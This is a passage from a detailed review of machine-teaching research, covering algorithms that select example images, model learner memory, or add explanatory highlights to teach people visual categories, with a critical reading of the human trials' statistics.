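images. In words, its lesson is longer than the shortest lesson for a stricter tolerance by at most a logarithmic factor. The stricter tolerance can be very strict indeed. With 339 equally likely rules, as many as Singla and colleagues used for woodpeckers, and a tolerance of 10%, STRICT needs at most about eight times as many images as the shortest lesson that leaves an error of 0.015%. If no lesson can achieve that with the images available, the bound is infinite and says nothing. This happens in the four-image example, where showing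 every image still leaves an expected error of 10%.

The second theorem gives an actual number of images, for rules that separate the categories with a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions). STRICT brings the expected error below ε after at most

$$m = 8\,\ln^2\frac{2}{\varepsilon}$$

images, which is about 72 for a tolerance of 10% and 109 for 5%. The theorem requires a rich supply of images. The candidate rules cut the feature space into regions within which they all agree, and every region has to contain at least *m* images. The butterfly task below used 16 lines, which divide a plane into at least 17 regions, so a 10% tolerance would require more than 1,200 images. The teaching set had 160. The supplementary proof also contains a bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, although the theorem as stated leaves this out.

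Neither theorem therefore predicts how many images people needed in the experiments, where the longest lesson had nine. The theorems do show that greedy selection is a sensible way to solve the problem as posed.

### Where the features and rules came from

To run STRICT on real images, the experimenter has to supply a feature space and a list of rules that people might use. Singla and colleagues did this differently for each of their three tasks.

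For the first, they drew artificial insects of two invented species, Vespula and Weevil, which differed in the size of the head relative to the body and the colour contrast between head and body. Vespula have large, contrasting heads. They knew the feature space because they had designed it, and the rules were straight lines through its centre in eight orientations. These rules covered learners who ignore a feature, use it correctly or use it the wrong way round.

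For the second task, telling butterflies from moths, the researchers had photographs of four species but no ready-made features. They asked 60 crowd workers to label all 160 teaching images as butterfly or not. From these labels, existing software placed each image on a two-dimensional map and drew a line for each worker that best explained that worker's labels. The researchers randomly chose 15 of these lines as the candidate rules. The target was the line that best separated the true categories. This method usefully bases the rules on mistakes people really make, such as taking certain moths for butterflies.

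The third task was to tell the endangered red-cockaded woodpecker from two common species. Crowd workers had already described each photograph by 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the forehead was black. Singla and colleagues kept the 13 that varied most between woodpecker species. A rule could count each attribute as evidence for the red-cockaded woodpecker, count it as evidence against, or ignore it. They included all 338 rules that used one or two attributes, plus a target rule that used three. The target rule counted a solid breast, a solid belly and a red crown as evidence against.

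In all three tasks, Singla and colleagues removed the teaching images that the target rule misclassified. Their theory requires a target rule that fits every label, and without the removal no candidate rule would have done so. This removed only a few of the photographs but probably many of the insect images. If the published spread of the features is a variance, as the notation indicates, the two species overlap so much that even the best straight line misclassifies about 32% of insects. The species would then have overlapped less in the lesson than in the test, because Singla and colleagues generated new insects for the test and mention no such filtering of them. A worker who misclassified 35% of the test insects would have been close to the best attainable score.

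Each of these targets was a simple rule fitted to the ground truth, using features that the researchers had designed or crowd workers had supplied. None was a trained network's concept. The experiments are evidence about the teaching method and these categories, but they don't show whether STRICT could teach a rule based on features that people don't normally use.

### The Mechanical Turk trials

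Singla and colleagues then taught another 1,600 workers on Mechanical Turk. As usual, workers made guesses and received feedback during the lesson, then took a test on new images without feedback. Groups received lessons of different lengths, with images chosen by STRICT, by the set-cover teacher or at random, and one group in each task received no lesson. STRICT used α = 2.

| Task | Workers | Images in the lesson | Images in the test | STRICT against no teaching | STRICT against random examples |
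|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 780 | 1, 3, 5 or 7 | 10 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.05 |
| Butterflies and moths | 300 | 1, 5 or 9 | 10 | p = 0.01 | none reported |
| Woodpeckers | 520 | 1, 3, 5 or 7 | 16 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.07 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the teaching method had no effect. There is strong evidence that people learned something useful about these categories from fewer than ten images. In all three tasks, workers taught by STRICT did better than untaught workers, and their errors fell steadily as the lesson got longer. These results are more informative about learnability than those of the 2015 and 2018 image experiments, which had no untaught groups.

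The evidence that STRICT chooses better images than random selection does is much weaker. Its groups had lower average errors than the random groups in all three tasks, but the difference was borderline for the insects and did not reach the usual 5% significance threshold for the woodpeckers. STRICT's advantage over the set-cover teacher, which assumes an error-free learner, was clearer for the woodpeckers (p = 0.002) than for the insects (p = 0.05). This suggests that the assumption can make teaching substantially worse.

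These comparisons had little statistical power. Singla and colleagues averaged each group's scores and paired groups whose lessons had the same length, so the insect and woodpecker comparisons each seem to rest on only four pairs of averages. The groups were also small for such short tests. Each insect group had 60 workers, and by the sample-size formula given earlier, comparing two groups of that size on a ten-image test can reliably detect only differences of at least about 9 to 11 points. STRICT may well have a modest advantage over random selection that the trials could not establish.

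### Why the guarantee does not extend to people

Both theorems are about the expected error calculated from the learner formula. They hold for a learner who has the assumed prior, α and features, uses a rule from the list, and never forgets which rules past images contradicted. A person may use a rule that is not on the list, such as one based on the background of a photograph, and then the calculation doesn't predict what that person will do next. The expected error also refers to the teaching images. The theorems don't cover the further assumption that people who can sort those images can sort new ones, which the trials tested.

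The formula does not exactly match even the learner that Singla and colleagues describe in words. Their lemma states that the formula gives the probability that a learner holds each rule at any point in the lesson, but this is exactly true only when α is infinite. When α is finite, the learner they describe abandons contradicted rules faster than the formula implies, because everyone whose rule has just failed has to draw again. In the four-image example, this difference changes the choice of first image. Simulating the jumps directly gives an expected error of 17.0% after image A and 16.4% after image B, so B would be slightly better.

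Some wrong assumptions about a learner do more harm than others. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) call it clearly unrealistic to assume that a teacher knows a human learner perfectly. They studied a close relative of STRICT in which every contradiction reduces a rule's weight by the same fraction, called the learning rate. Errors in the prior are fairly harmless. If the teacher's estimate for each rule is within 20% of the truth, the learner's final error is at most one and a half times the tolerance. But for any error in the learning rate, however small, there are problems in which the learner ends up wrong at least half the time.

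That is a worst case, and simulations with the artificial insects were more encouraging. When Singla and colleagues taught simulated learners with several values of α, a teacher using any value from 1 to 5 did about as well as one using the true value. But these learners otherwise followed STRICT's model, so the result is weak evidence about people who don't. According to Devidze and colleagues, a teacher with the wrong learning rate fails mainly because it stops at the wrong time. They suggest measuring the learner's progress during the lesson to decide when to stop. The Mechanical Turk trials avoided the problem by fixing the length of each lesson in advance.

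STRICT also has a practical weakness. Mac Aodha and colleagues found that with straight-line rules it tends to choose outliers, images far from the rest in the feature space. This happens because a straight-line rule's score grows with an image's distance from the line. In the learner formula, a distant image that the rule gets wrong therefore counts as a very confident mistake and removes nearly all of the rule's weight. In the four-image example, A beat B for the same reason. But a photograph can be an outlier because of an odd camera angle or an unusual specimen, and a person who studies it may learn little about ordinary members of the category. Mac Aodha and colleagues therefore favoured typical images in EXPLAIN, their extension of STRICT, which also shows learners the decisive image regions.

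## Does it help to adapt to the learner or to model human memory?

A fixed sequence gives the same lesson to someone who grasps the categories after three images and to someone who is still guessing after ten. An adaptive teacher can avoid this, but it must keep estimating what the learner knows from very little data, because a lesson of 15 images yields only 15 clicks.

### Expected error reduction

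The adaptive method that Johns and colleagues tested in 2015 is called expected error reduction. Unlike STRICT, it needs no list of rules that learners might be using. It assumes only that people tend to give similar images the same name. The algorithm treats the images as points in a graph and gives each pair a similarity

$$w_{ij} = e^{-\gamma \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2}$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the positions of the two images in a network's feature space and γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. When a learner names an image, the algorithm fixes that image's category at the learner's answer, right or wrong. It then spreads the answers through the graph, a technique called label propagation. Every image the learner has not yet seen gets an estimate $f_i$, the probability that the learner would put it in each category, and this has to equal the average of the estimates for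 all other images, weighted by similarity:

$$f_i = \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} f_j}{\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}}$$

Suppose a learner has called one butterfly a monarch and another a viceroy, and only one image remains. If that image has a similarity of 0.8 to the first butterfly and 0.2 to the second, the algorithm estimates an 80% chance that the learner would call it a monarch.

To choose the next image, the algorithm tries out every candidate $x_p$. It supposes that the learner sees the candidate and names it correctly, recalculates all the estimates, and adds up the errors it would still expect on the unseen images, *U*:

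$$\text{next image} = \arg\min_{x_p} \sum_{i \in U} \left(1 - \hat{P}^{+p}(y_i \mid x_i)\right)$$

Here $\hat{P}^{+p}(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the estimated probability that the learner would then label image *i* correctly. The rule favours images with many neighbours. If learning one image would raise the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 70% on 30 similar images, the expected number of errors would fall by nine. Learning an odd image with no close neighbours can reduce expected errors by at most about one. Lessons therefore tend to start with typical images and move later to the borders between categories.

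Johns and colleagues compared this method with four others on handwritten Chinese characters, butterflies, seabed animals and leaves. They tested each combination of material and method on 25 to 35 people. Each person saw three teaching images per category, 9 to 15 in all, and ten test images per category.

| Teacher | How it picks the next image | Average test score | p-value against expected error reduction |
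|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error reduction | Largest predicted fall in errors, given the learner's answers | 73% | |
| Random | By chance | 67% | 0.014 |
| Worst-predicted | The image the learner is estimated to be most wrong about | 66% | 0.003 |
| Fixed order | As expected error reduction, but assuming that every answer is right | 64% | < 0.0001 |
| Class centroids | One of the most central images, repeatedly | 58% | < 0.0001 |

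The adaptive method produced the highest scores on three of the four sets of material, all except the leaves. Its lead over random selection is 6 points, and the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 11 points. With four comparisons, a strict correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, which this result just misses. Guessing would have scored about 26% on average, so people scored 41 points above chance with random examples and 47 points above chance with the adaptive method.

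The comparison with the fixed order comes closest to isolating the effect of adaptation, because the two methods, which scored 9 points apart, use the same selection rule and only the adaptive one responds to the learner's real answers. But the fixed order was calculated for a learner who is never wrong, while the real participants began by guessing, so it probably moved on from categories they had not yet learned. A fixed order calculated for a learner who makes mistakes might have closed some of the gap.

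The adaptive method records the learner's guess but fails to account for the correction that follows. If someone calls a viceroy a monarch and then sees the right answer, the algorithm still models them as believing that image shows a monarch. Johns and colleagues did not let learners relabel such images because the algorithm might then show the same ones until the learner got them right, and people would soon find a way to cheat.

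### Teaching people who recall only a few examples

A teacher can also take account of human limits without watching the learner at all. In 2014 Patil, Zhu and colleagues, in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, built a fixed lesson around an exemplar model, a standard psychological theory in which people store the examples they have seen and classify a new item by its similarity to them. For items that vary along one dimension, such as lines of different lengths, the probability of answering "long" is

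$$P(\text{long} \mid x) = \frac{(b + S_{\text{long}})^{\gamma}}{(b + S_{\text{long}})^{\gamma} + (b + S_{\text{short}})^{\gamma}}, \qquad S_{k} = \sum_{i \in k} e^{-c\,|x - x_i|}$$

$S_{\text{long}}$ is the item's total similarity to the stored long lines, and $S_{\text{short}}$ is its total similarity to the stored short ones. The constant *b* represents irrelevant material in memory, and *c* sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The exponent γ, unrelated to the γ above, represents memory capacity. When γ is high, a slight advantage in similarity determines the answer. When it is low, the person in effect consults only a few stored examples, which sometimes come from the wrong category.

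Patil and colleagues fitted the model to data from an earlier experiment, which gave γ = 4.8 for the low-capacity learner, and set γ ten times higher for a learner with nearly unlimited capacity. The boundary between short and long lines was at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After a lesson of ten short lines at 0.435 and ten long ones at 0.565, the fitted model gives the low-capacity learner a 72% chance of calling a line at 0.7 "long". If the lesson lines are at 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the chance rises to 93%. The high-capacity learner is almost certain to be right after either lesson.

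For the low-capacity learner, the best lesson therefore puts each category's examples in a tight clump far from the boundary. Psychologists call such examples idealised, because they leave out the ambiguous cases that people will meet in the test. The two-example lesson in teaching dimension theory does the reverse, placing both examples very close to the boundary.

In the trial, 600 Mechanical Turk workers each studied 20 lines and then classified 60 without feedback. One group studied clumps of lines far from the boundary, another studied clumps near it, and a third studied lines spread evenly outwards from the boundary. The rest studied random lines. Workers who studied the far clumps or the even spread did significantly better on the test than those who studied random lines, and workers who studied the near clumps did significantly worse. When shown the two lines closest to the boundary,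 97% of workers could tell which was longer, so poor eyesight does not explain why the near clumps failed.

That is good evidence that a teacher who assumes the learner has a perfect memory can do harm. The evidence that people need the exact lesson the model recommends is weaker. The far clumps and the even spread did not produce significantly different results, and the even spread imitates a lesson that psychologists had already devised by intuition. The random group was also at a disadvantage because its labels were drawn from the test's overlapping categories. A line just above the boundary was sometimes labelled "short", while the other three groups saw only consistent labels. Some of the benefit of idealised examples may come from removing those contradictions.

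Lines of different lengths also vary in only one way, whereas natural categories vary in many, and tightly clustered examples show the learner very little of that variety. Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues, in *Model-guided search for optimal natural-science-category training exemplars* (2019), used an exemplar model to search for the best examples for teaching types of rock, and compared four kinds of training. People who had seen a broad range of examples from each type classified new rocks significantly better than people who had trained on small, focused sets. The model predicted this, but other results departed systematically from its predictions. Idealised examples should therefore help most when the difficulty comes from a noisy boundary, and least when each category contains many different-looking things, as most image categories in machine teaching do.

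### A teacher that assumes an optimal student

By contrast, the MaxGrad algorithm in *Gradient-Based Algorithms for Machine Teaching* (Wang, Nagrecha and Vasconcelos, 2021) assumes that a human learner always finds the rule with the smallest loss on the examples seen so far. The loss penalises both wrong answers and hesitant ones. The reason for this assumption is that people usually learn at least as well as machines do from a handful of examples.

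MaxGrad works with a simulated student, a classifier that starts with general visual knowledge and none of the categories to be taught. In each round the algorithm trains this classifier on the teaching set, then adds the images it handles worst. For two categories, the score of a candidate image is

$$\xi_i = e^{-2 y_i f(x_i)}$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label, +1 or −1, and $f(x_i)$ is the simulated student's answer, whose sign gives the category and whose size gives the confidence. An image that the simulated student gets wrong with a confidence of 1 scores 7.4, and an image it gets right with the same confidence scores 0.14. People then study the resulting images. Their own answers play no part in the selection, so for them MaxGrad is a fixed sequence.

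Wang and colleagues report that MaxGrad substantially outperformed earlier algorithms with both Mechanical Turk workers and simulated students. The table of human results in Wang's dissertation, *Scaling up Recognition in Expert Domains with Crowd-source Annotations* (2022), indicates that the researchers implemented some of the rival methods themselves, and these versions may not have performed quite as their inventors intended.

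This result is surprising given the 2015 result, because MaxGrad's selection rule closely resembles the worst-predicted rule, which did no better than random selection. But the worst-predicted rule estimated what the student knew from a real learner's first guesses, whereas MaxGrad uses a simulated student updated with every correct label shown so far. An image that the simulated student still gets wrong is more likely to contain something the lesson has not yet covered. This may be why hard images helped with MaxGrad but not in the 2015 experiment, although the two experiments also used different feature spaces.

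MaxGrad can't help to decide whether a concept is learnable, because it is based on the assumption that the student can learn it. Wang and colleagues prove that their optimal student always reaches the best rule if it can study enough examples, so the teacher affects only how fast it learns. We don't know whether people would also reach the best rule with enough examples.

### Forgetting

People also forget during a lesson. Hunziker, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Multiple Concepts to a Forgetful Learner*, modelled this with a half-life for each item, as some language-learning software does. The probability of recalling an item *k* steps after its last appearance is

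$$P(\text{recall}) = 2^{-k/h}, \qquad h = 2^{\,a n_+ + b n_- + c}$$

Here *h* is the half-life, $n_+$ and $n_-$ count the learner's past successes and failures with the item, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. For rare animals, Hunziker and colleagues set *a* to 3, *b* to 1.5 and *c* to 0. One correct answer then gives a half-life of eight steps, and one wrong answer less than three. If 15 animals appear in strict rotation, the learner has a 27% chance of remembering an animal at its second appearance if the first answer was correct, and about a 3% chance if it was wrong. The algorithm therefore repeats animals sooner when the learner gets them wrong. At each step it shows the card that most increases average recall across all the items over the rest of the session.

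In two apps, people studied 15 items in 40 steps, with a quiz before and after. The German vocabulary app had 20 learners per method and the animal app had 80. The table gives the average improvement between the quizzes.

| Teacher | German words | Animal species |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, with the forgetting model | 57 points | 48 points |
| Item with the lowest estimated recall | 49 points | 41 points |
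| Strict rotation | 46 points | 39 points |
| Random | 47 points | 25 points |

The greedy teacher's 22-point lead over random selection in the animal app is far larger than any lead in the category experiments. This is probably partly because 40 random draws from 15 animals leave out about one animal and show two or three others only once. Rotation avoids this without any model of the learner. The greedy teacher beat rotation by about 9 points with animals and 11 with words. The teacher that always showed the item with the lowest estimated recall also used people's answers, but it beat rotation by only 2 or 3 points, so knowing what a learner is about to forget does not help much without a good rule for using that knowledge.

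The published p-values are too low, because Hunziker and colleagues counted every pairing of a person and an item as an independent observation. In the German app, 20 people counted as 300 observations. More importantly for learnability, each animal had only one picture, so learners had to remember the name that went with it but never had to recognise the species in a new photograph.

Zhou, Nelakurthi and He (2018), in *Unlearn What You Have Learned*, did test forgetful learners on new images. Their algorithm, JEDI, assumes that a learner holds a straight-line rule and adjusts it after each example, and that the pull of earlier examples decays:

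$$v_t = \beta v_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta v_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the learner's rule after *t* examples, $g_t$ is the correction from the latest example, η is the learning rate and β is the fraction of earlier corrections kept at each step. JEDI picks the image that should bring $w_t$ closest to the target rule, and it can repeat images. To estimate β for each person, Zhou and colleagues asked people to put a shuffled series of pictures back in order. Someone who correctly ordered four pictures on average got a β of 0.75, which means that an example loses about three-quarters of its influence after five more examples.

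Fifty-eight graduate students then learned to tell wild from domestic animals, 30 with cats and 28 with members of the dog family. JEDI produced the largest gain in both groups, and with cats it was the only method with a gain above zero. Zhou and colleagues also tried expected error reduction, which did worse than both JEDI and a similar teacher without memory decay.

These results are weak evidence. The students were split among four methods, leaving about seven per method for each kind of animal. By the sample-size formula given earlier, groups that small can reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more. JEDI also gave 40 images to people with long memories and 20 to people with short ones, while everyone else saw 30. Zhou and colleagues defined the gain as test accuracy minus accuracy during teaching, so a method that shows harder images during teaching gets a larger gain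 even if its learners do no better on the test.

### Inferring the learner's rule from data

All these learner models come from a researcher's theory of how people learn. In *Visual Knowledge Tracing*, Kondapaneni, Perona and Mac Aodha (2022) instead trained a neural network to predict learners' answers. They recruited 150 people for each of three tasks: butterflies, retinal scans, and invented creatures called Greebles that differ subtly in body length and colour. Each person saw 30 random teaching images with feedback, then 15 test images without feedback.

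The most interpretable version of the network takes a person's history of images, answers and corrections and produces a linear classifier, which represents the rule the person is using at that moment. It then applies this rule to the next image. The image features are the same for everybody and don't change, so the network tracks only how people reweight them. It can't represent someone starting to notice a new feature, which trainees may have to do to learn an unfamiliar model concept.

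On butterflies and retinal scans, this method predicted new learners' answers better than simpler models did, by about 8% and 6% in average precision. On Greebles it was about 3% worse than a model in which everyone uses the same unchanging rule. Kondapaneni and colleagues attribute this to people learning little in that task, which left few changes to trace. When the network predicts a learner's answer, it also receives the image's correct label. It performs much worse without it, so some of its success comes from that label.

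Kondapaneni and colleagues did not use the traced rules to choose images, so we still don't know whether better tracing leads to better teaching. The median learner taught with random images got 13 of 15 retinal scans right, compared with 5 expected from guessing. The median was 11 of 15 for butterflies, compared with 3 from guessing, and 9 for Greebles, compared with 5.

### How people choose examples

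Human teachers don't choose examples at random, even though they have no explicit model of the learner. In *What Makes a Good Example?*, Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) showed 24 adults three invented alien species, each forming a continuum between two different-looking creatures. Participants picked one, two or three examples to teach a trainee about each species. With one example, they most often chose the midpoint, though only 26% of choices fell there. With two, they most often chose both ends, and with three, both ends and the middle.

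Qiu and colleagues compared these choices with rules computed from the features of two image networks. One rule picked the most typical images, and another picked the images that differed most from each other. A third, called representativity, picked the set *S* that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \in S}\ \text{sim}(i,j)$$

so that each of the *N* images has something similar to it in the set. Representativity, alone or combined with diversity, came closest to people's choices, and typicality did badly once people could pick more than one example. Features from a vision transformer generally fitted better than those from an older convolutional network. The measure of fit is rather coarse, however, because it compares how spread out and how central the chosen examples are, not which ones they are. With two examples to choose, the combined rule picked both ends, as people most often did,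 when it used the older network's features, but got the larger error.

Nobody was then taught with these examples, so the experiment can't show that people choose well. Their preferences do agree with two of the results above. Repeating the most central images was the worst method in 2015, and a broad range of rocks taught better than a narrow one. But participants were describing one species at a time. When the goal is to teach the boundary between two similar species, the ends of each range may be the most confusing examples to show.

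### What adaptation adds beyond random examples

For visual categories tested on new images, the best estimate of the benefit of adaptation is still the 6-point gain over random selection that Johns and colleagues found. That gain is useful in a training course, but it is small compared with what people learn from random images. Random selection was also hard to beat with any other method in that experiment, probably because it shows people the real variety of each category and does not depend on assumptions about the learner that may be false. A more elaborate rule can easily lose both advantages.

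A cleaner test would pair each adaptively taught person with a second learner who sees the same images in the same order. The algorithm would choose images based only on the first person's mistakes, so any difference in their scores would come from adaptation. If the two did equally well, the benefit would come from the kind of images the algorithm tends to pick, and a fixed sequence could provide it more simply.

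Random examples are the sensible place to start when testing whether people can learn a concept. They require no feature space or learner model, and if people do well with them, the question is largely settled. If people score close to chance, an improvement of the size found in 2015 would not change the result much.

Adaptive teaching may also be least reliable for the concepts that matter most here. Johns and colleagues assumed that images close together in their feature space, which they had tuned with the correct labels for each task, also look alike to people. This is reasonable for butterflies. But if a model sorts images by a pattern that people don't notice, two images can be close together in its feature space and look unrelated to the learner. Label propagation would then overestimate what the learner knows, and the algorithm would stop showing images that the learner still needs.

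## Does pointing to the decisive image regions help people learn?

A well-chosen image teaches little to someone who looks at the wrong part of it. For example, people can study the outline of a butterfly's wing when only a thin band across the wing separates two species. A highlight directs them to the band, and they also learn something about the network that produced the highlight.

### How a network produces a highlight

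Mac Aodha and colleagues made their highlights with class activation mapping, a technique for convolutional networks, which process an image as a grid of locations. The last convolutional layer of their network responded to 64 learned patterns and recorded how strongly each one appeared at each location. To score a category, such a network averages each pattern's strength over the whole image, multiplies the averages by the category's weights and adds up the results. A class activation map applies the same weights at each location separately:

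$$e(j) = \sum_{k} w_c^k f_j^k(x) + b_c$$

Here $f_j^k(x)$ is the strength of pattern *k* at location *j*, $w_c^k$ is the weight of that pattern for category *c*, and $b_c$ is a constant. Suppose a dark band has a weight of 2 for "viceroy" and a green leaf a weight of −0.5. Leaving out the constant, a location where the band has a strength of 0.9 scores 1.8, and a location where the leaf has a strength of 0.8 scores −0.4. The researchers then rescaled the map to run from 0 to 1 and laid it over the photograph.

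The map is coarse, with each cell covering at least 8 by 8 pixels of an image 128 pixels wide. It also sums all the patterns, so a bright spot doesn't show which pattern the network found there. Mac Aodha and colleagues used the weights of the correct category, so if the network misclassified an image, the highlight would mark evidence for the right answer rather than the reason for the mistake.

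### What EXPLAIN adds to STRICT

EXPLAIN chooses images much as STRICT does, but it prefers images that have clear highlights and are typical of their category. It also handles more than two categories, by keeping a separate set of weights for each question of the form "monarch or not?". For each rule *h* that a learner might hold, the weight after a lesson is

$$w(h) = P_0(h)\prod_{t\,:\,h\text{ wrong}} \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha h(x_t)y_t}}\ \prod_{t} E_t D_t$$

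$$E_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\text{diff}(e_t)}}, \qquad D_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma\,\text{dist}(x_t)}}$$

The first product is STRICT's penalty for mistakes. $E_t$ depends on how hard the highlight is to read, which the algorithm estimates from the highlight's entropy, the average of $-e(j)\log e(j)$ over all pixels. Only pixels with values between 0 and 1 add to the entropy, so a crisp map counts as easy to read. $D_t$ depends on the image's average squared distance from the others in its category. $E_t$ is near 0.5 for a clear highlight and approaches 1 for an unclear one, while $D_t$ is near 0.5 for a typical image and approaches 1 for an unusual one. Typical images with clear highlights therefore remove more weight.

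Mac Aodha and colleagues present the new factors as a model of a learner who rejects wrong rules more confidently after a clear explanation. But the formula multiplies the weights of right and wrong rules by the same factors, so they would cancel out in the learner's probabilities. They affect the lesson only because EXPLAIN, like STRICT, selects images using weights that it has not rescaled, and in effect they make it favor clear, typical images. The factors don't measure how much a person learns from a highlight, and a crisp map can still mark a leaf in the background.

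### Separating highlights from selection

In the 2018 trial, each group had about 40 people, and nobody saw highlights during the test. Someone guessing at random would score 20% on the butterflies and 33% on the retinal scans.

| Lesson | Butterflies | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|
| Random images, labels only | 65.2% | 51.1% |
| Random images with highlights | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| STRICT, labels only | 65.0% | 64.6% |
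| EXPLAIN, with highlights | 68.3% | 72.4% |

Between the two groups that saw random images, highlights added 2 points for butterflies and 12 for retinal scans. Between the two groups that saw highlights, image selection added 1 point for butterflies and 10 for retinal scans. EXPLAIN beat STRICT by 3 points for butterflies and 8 for retinal scans, but this lead mixes the effects of highlights and selection because the two algorithms also chose different images. The trial had no group that saw EXPLAIN's images without highlights, which would have separated the two effects.

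Groups of this size can reliably detect differences of about 9 to 12 points, by the sample-size formula given earlier. The butterfly results are therefore compatible with no effect, while the gain from highlights on retinal scans is probably real. Highlights on random images also added 12 points for handwritten Chinese characters, although EXPLAIN's own choice of images failed there.

The difference between the butterfly and scan results makes sense given the images. The scans were all aligned the same way and had no distracting background, so the maps picked out the signs of disease well. The butterflies appeared in varied poses and settings, and many learners still confused the three similar species at the end.

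However, people can learn the retinal categories without highlights. In the later experiment by Kondapaneni and colleagues, learners typically did well after seeing 30 random images with labels alone. Highlights may mainly have helped learners in the shorter lesson learn from fewer examples. The 2018 trial also had no group that saw meaningless highlights, so part of the gain could have come from people looking longer because of the flashing overlay.

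### Region swaps

A class activation map for "viceroy" marks every region that counts towards that classification, including the orange wings that monarchs also have. Counterfactual images show only what would have to change for the network to assign a particular other category.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu et al., 2019) found such changes by swapping regions between photographs of two bird species. The network represents each photograph as a grid of 49 cells, with 512 numbers per cell. The algorithm copies one cell from the second bird's grid over one cell of the first bird's, and the rest of the network classifies the result. It tries all 2,401 combinations, keeps the swap that most raises the probability of the second species, and repeats until the classification changes. For similar species, this took about five swaps on average. The swaps happen inside the network,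 so learners see two real photographs with the matching regions marked. For a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant, for example, the algorithm marked the beaks.

Twenty-six graduate students in machine learning then learned to tell pairs of species apart, with nine training images and five test images per pair. Those who saw region swaps averaged 78.8% on the test. Those who saw highlights from Grad-CAM, a generalisation of class activation mapping, averaged 74.3%, and those told only whether their answers were right averaged 71.1%. The evidence for these differences is weak. The lead of region swaps over right-or-wrong feedback alone reached 87% confidence, short of the usual 95%, and their lead over Grad-CAM reached only 51%. The design may have understated the benefit, because the highlights appeared only after a mistake, so a student who got six of the nine training birds right saw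 highlights for only three.

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, replaced the search with a product of three maps:

$$d_j = a_j(A)\,\left(\max_i a_i(B) - a_j(B)\right)\,a_j(s)$$

Here $a_j(A)$ and $a_j(B)$ measure how much location *j* supports species A and species B, and $a_j(s)$ measures how much it adds to the network's confidence. The product is large only at locations that strongly support A, hardly support B, and add a lot to the network's confidence. The algorithm then does the same for a photograph of B with the roles reversed. The algorithm was at least 50 times faster than the exhaustive search.

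One experiment taught people to distinguish two warblers that they can't separate by colour alone. Before the lesson, every participant answered "don't know" to all 20 test questions. Those who then saw ten pairs of photographs with everything outside the highlighted region darkened averaged 95%. People given the same kind of lesson with whole photographs averaged 77%, and those given randomly placed highlights averaged 60%. The 18-point lead over whole photographs suggests that the location of the highlight mattered. The random highlights did harm, presumably by hiding the useful parts. But the experiment used only one pair of species, and highlights may help much less with other pairs.

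Region swaps can also pair a wing with a head, which leaves the learner nothing to compare. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) therefore added a second score to the search to reward swaps between similar parts. This score comes from a separate network, trained on unlabelled images, that tends to group beaks with beaks and wings with wings. On a standard set of bird photographs, the share of first swaps that marked the same part on both birds rose from 17% to 40%.

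Vandenhende and colleagues ran a teaching trial with 25 people on Mechanical Turk, covering 155 pairs of species. For each species pair, participants studied ten pairs of photographs with everything outside the highlighted regions blurred, then classified ten test images. The researchers ran the trial once with random photographs and once with photographs chosen because their method matched parts in them better than rival methods did.

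| Source of the highlights | Random photographs | Photographs picked to favour the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 80.5% | 82.1% |
| Wang and Vasconcelos | 77.4% | 62.8% |
| Goyal and colleagues | 76.7% | 64.3% |

Only the random photographs allow a fair comparison, and on those the new method leads by 3 to 4 points. If each method produced 1,550 test answers, ten for each pair of species, a 3-point lead would be about twice its standard error. The real uncertainty is larger, because answers by the same person about the same birds are not independent. On the picked photographs, the new method did about as well as on the random ones, while the other methods' scores fell by 12 to 15 points. This is good evidence that mismatched highlights make a lesson worse when the rest of the image is blurred.

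The trial had no group that saw the whole photographs with labels, so it can't show whether any of the three methods helped. Blurring most of a bird removes useful information along with distractions. In the warbler experiment, people who saw whole photographs scored 77%, about the same as people taught with the two older methods in this trial. The species were different, so the comparison is loose, but some of these highlights may well have added nothing.

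### Highlights based on experts' attention

Highlights can also come from human experts. Roads, Mozer and Busey (2016), in *Using Highlighting to Train Attentional Expertise*, recorded where fingerprint examiners looked and had novices follow the same path. A red spot blinked at the expert's first fixation, and when the novice looked there, the spot moved to the next one. After 64 trials, the 12 novices looked at prints more like experts do, including prints they had not trained on. Twelve others, who followed novices' eye movements, showed no such shift.

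This shows that people can keep looking in the right places after the highlights have gone, at least for a few minutes. They probably learned something rather general. A third group followed experts' eye movements recorded on a different print, so the spots did not fall on the fine details that examiners compare. Their gaze also became more like the experts', and the change was not significantly smaller than in the first group. They may have learned to look near the centre of a print, where the overall flow of the ridges is easiest to see. Roads and colleagues did not ask participants whether the prints matched, so the experiment doesn't show that looking in better places improved their judgement.

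*Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me* (Chang, Pang and colleagues, 2021) estimated expert attention from a bird classifier instead of from eye movements. It estimated novice attention from ordinary people's descriptions of the same photographs, and highlighted the regions that only the classifier used. Fifty people then retried 2,407 questions they had got wrong. Each question showed a photograph of a bird and asked which of five others showed the same species. People corrected 53% of their mistakes with these highlights, 47% with highlights of all the regions the classifier used, and 40% with highlights of the regions novices already notice. Three highlighted regions worked best, and people did much worse with seven.

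Some of those corrections would have happened anyway, since a fresh guess among five photographs is right 20% of the time. No group retried the questions without highlights, so the experiment doesn't show how many. More importantly, people answered with the highlights on screen, so the experiment shows that highlights help people use a photograph, but not that people learned anything they could apply without the highlights.

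### Learning to predict the model

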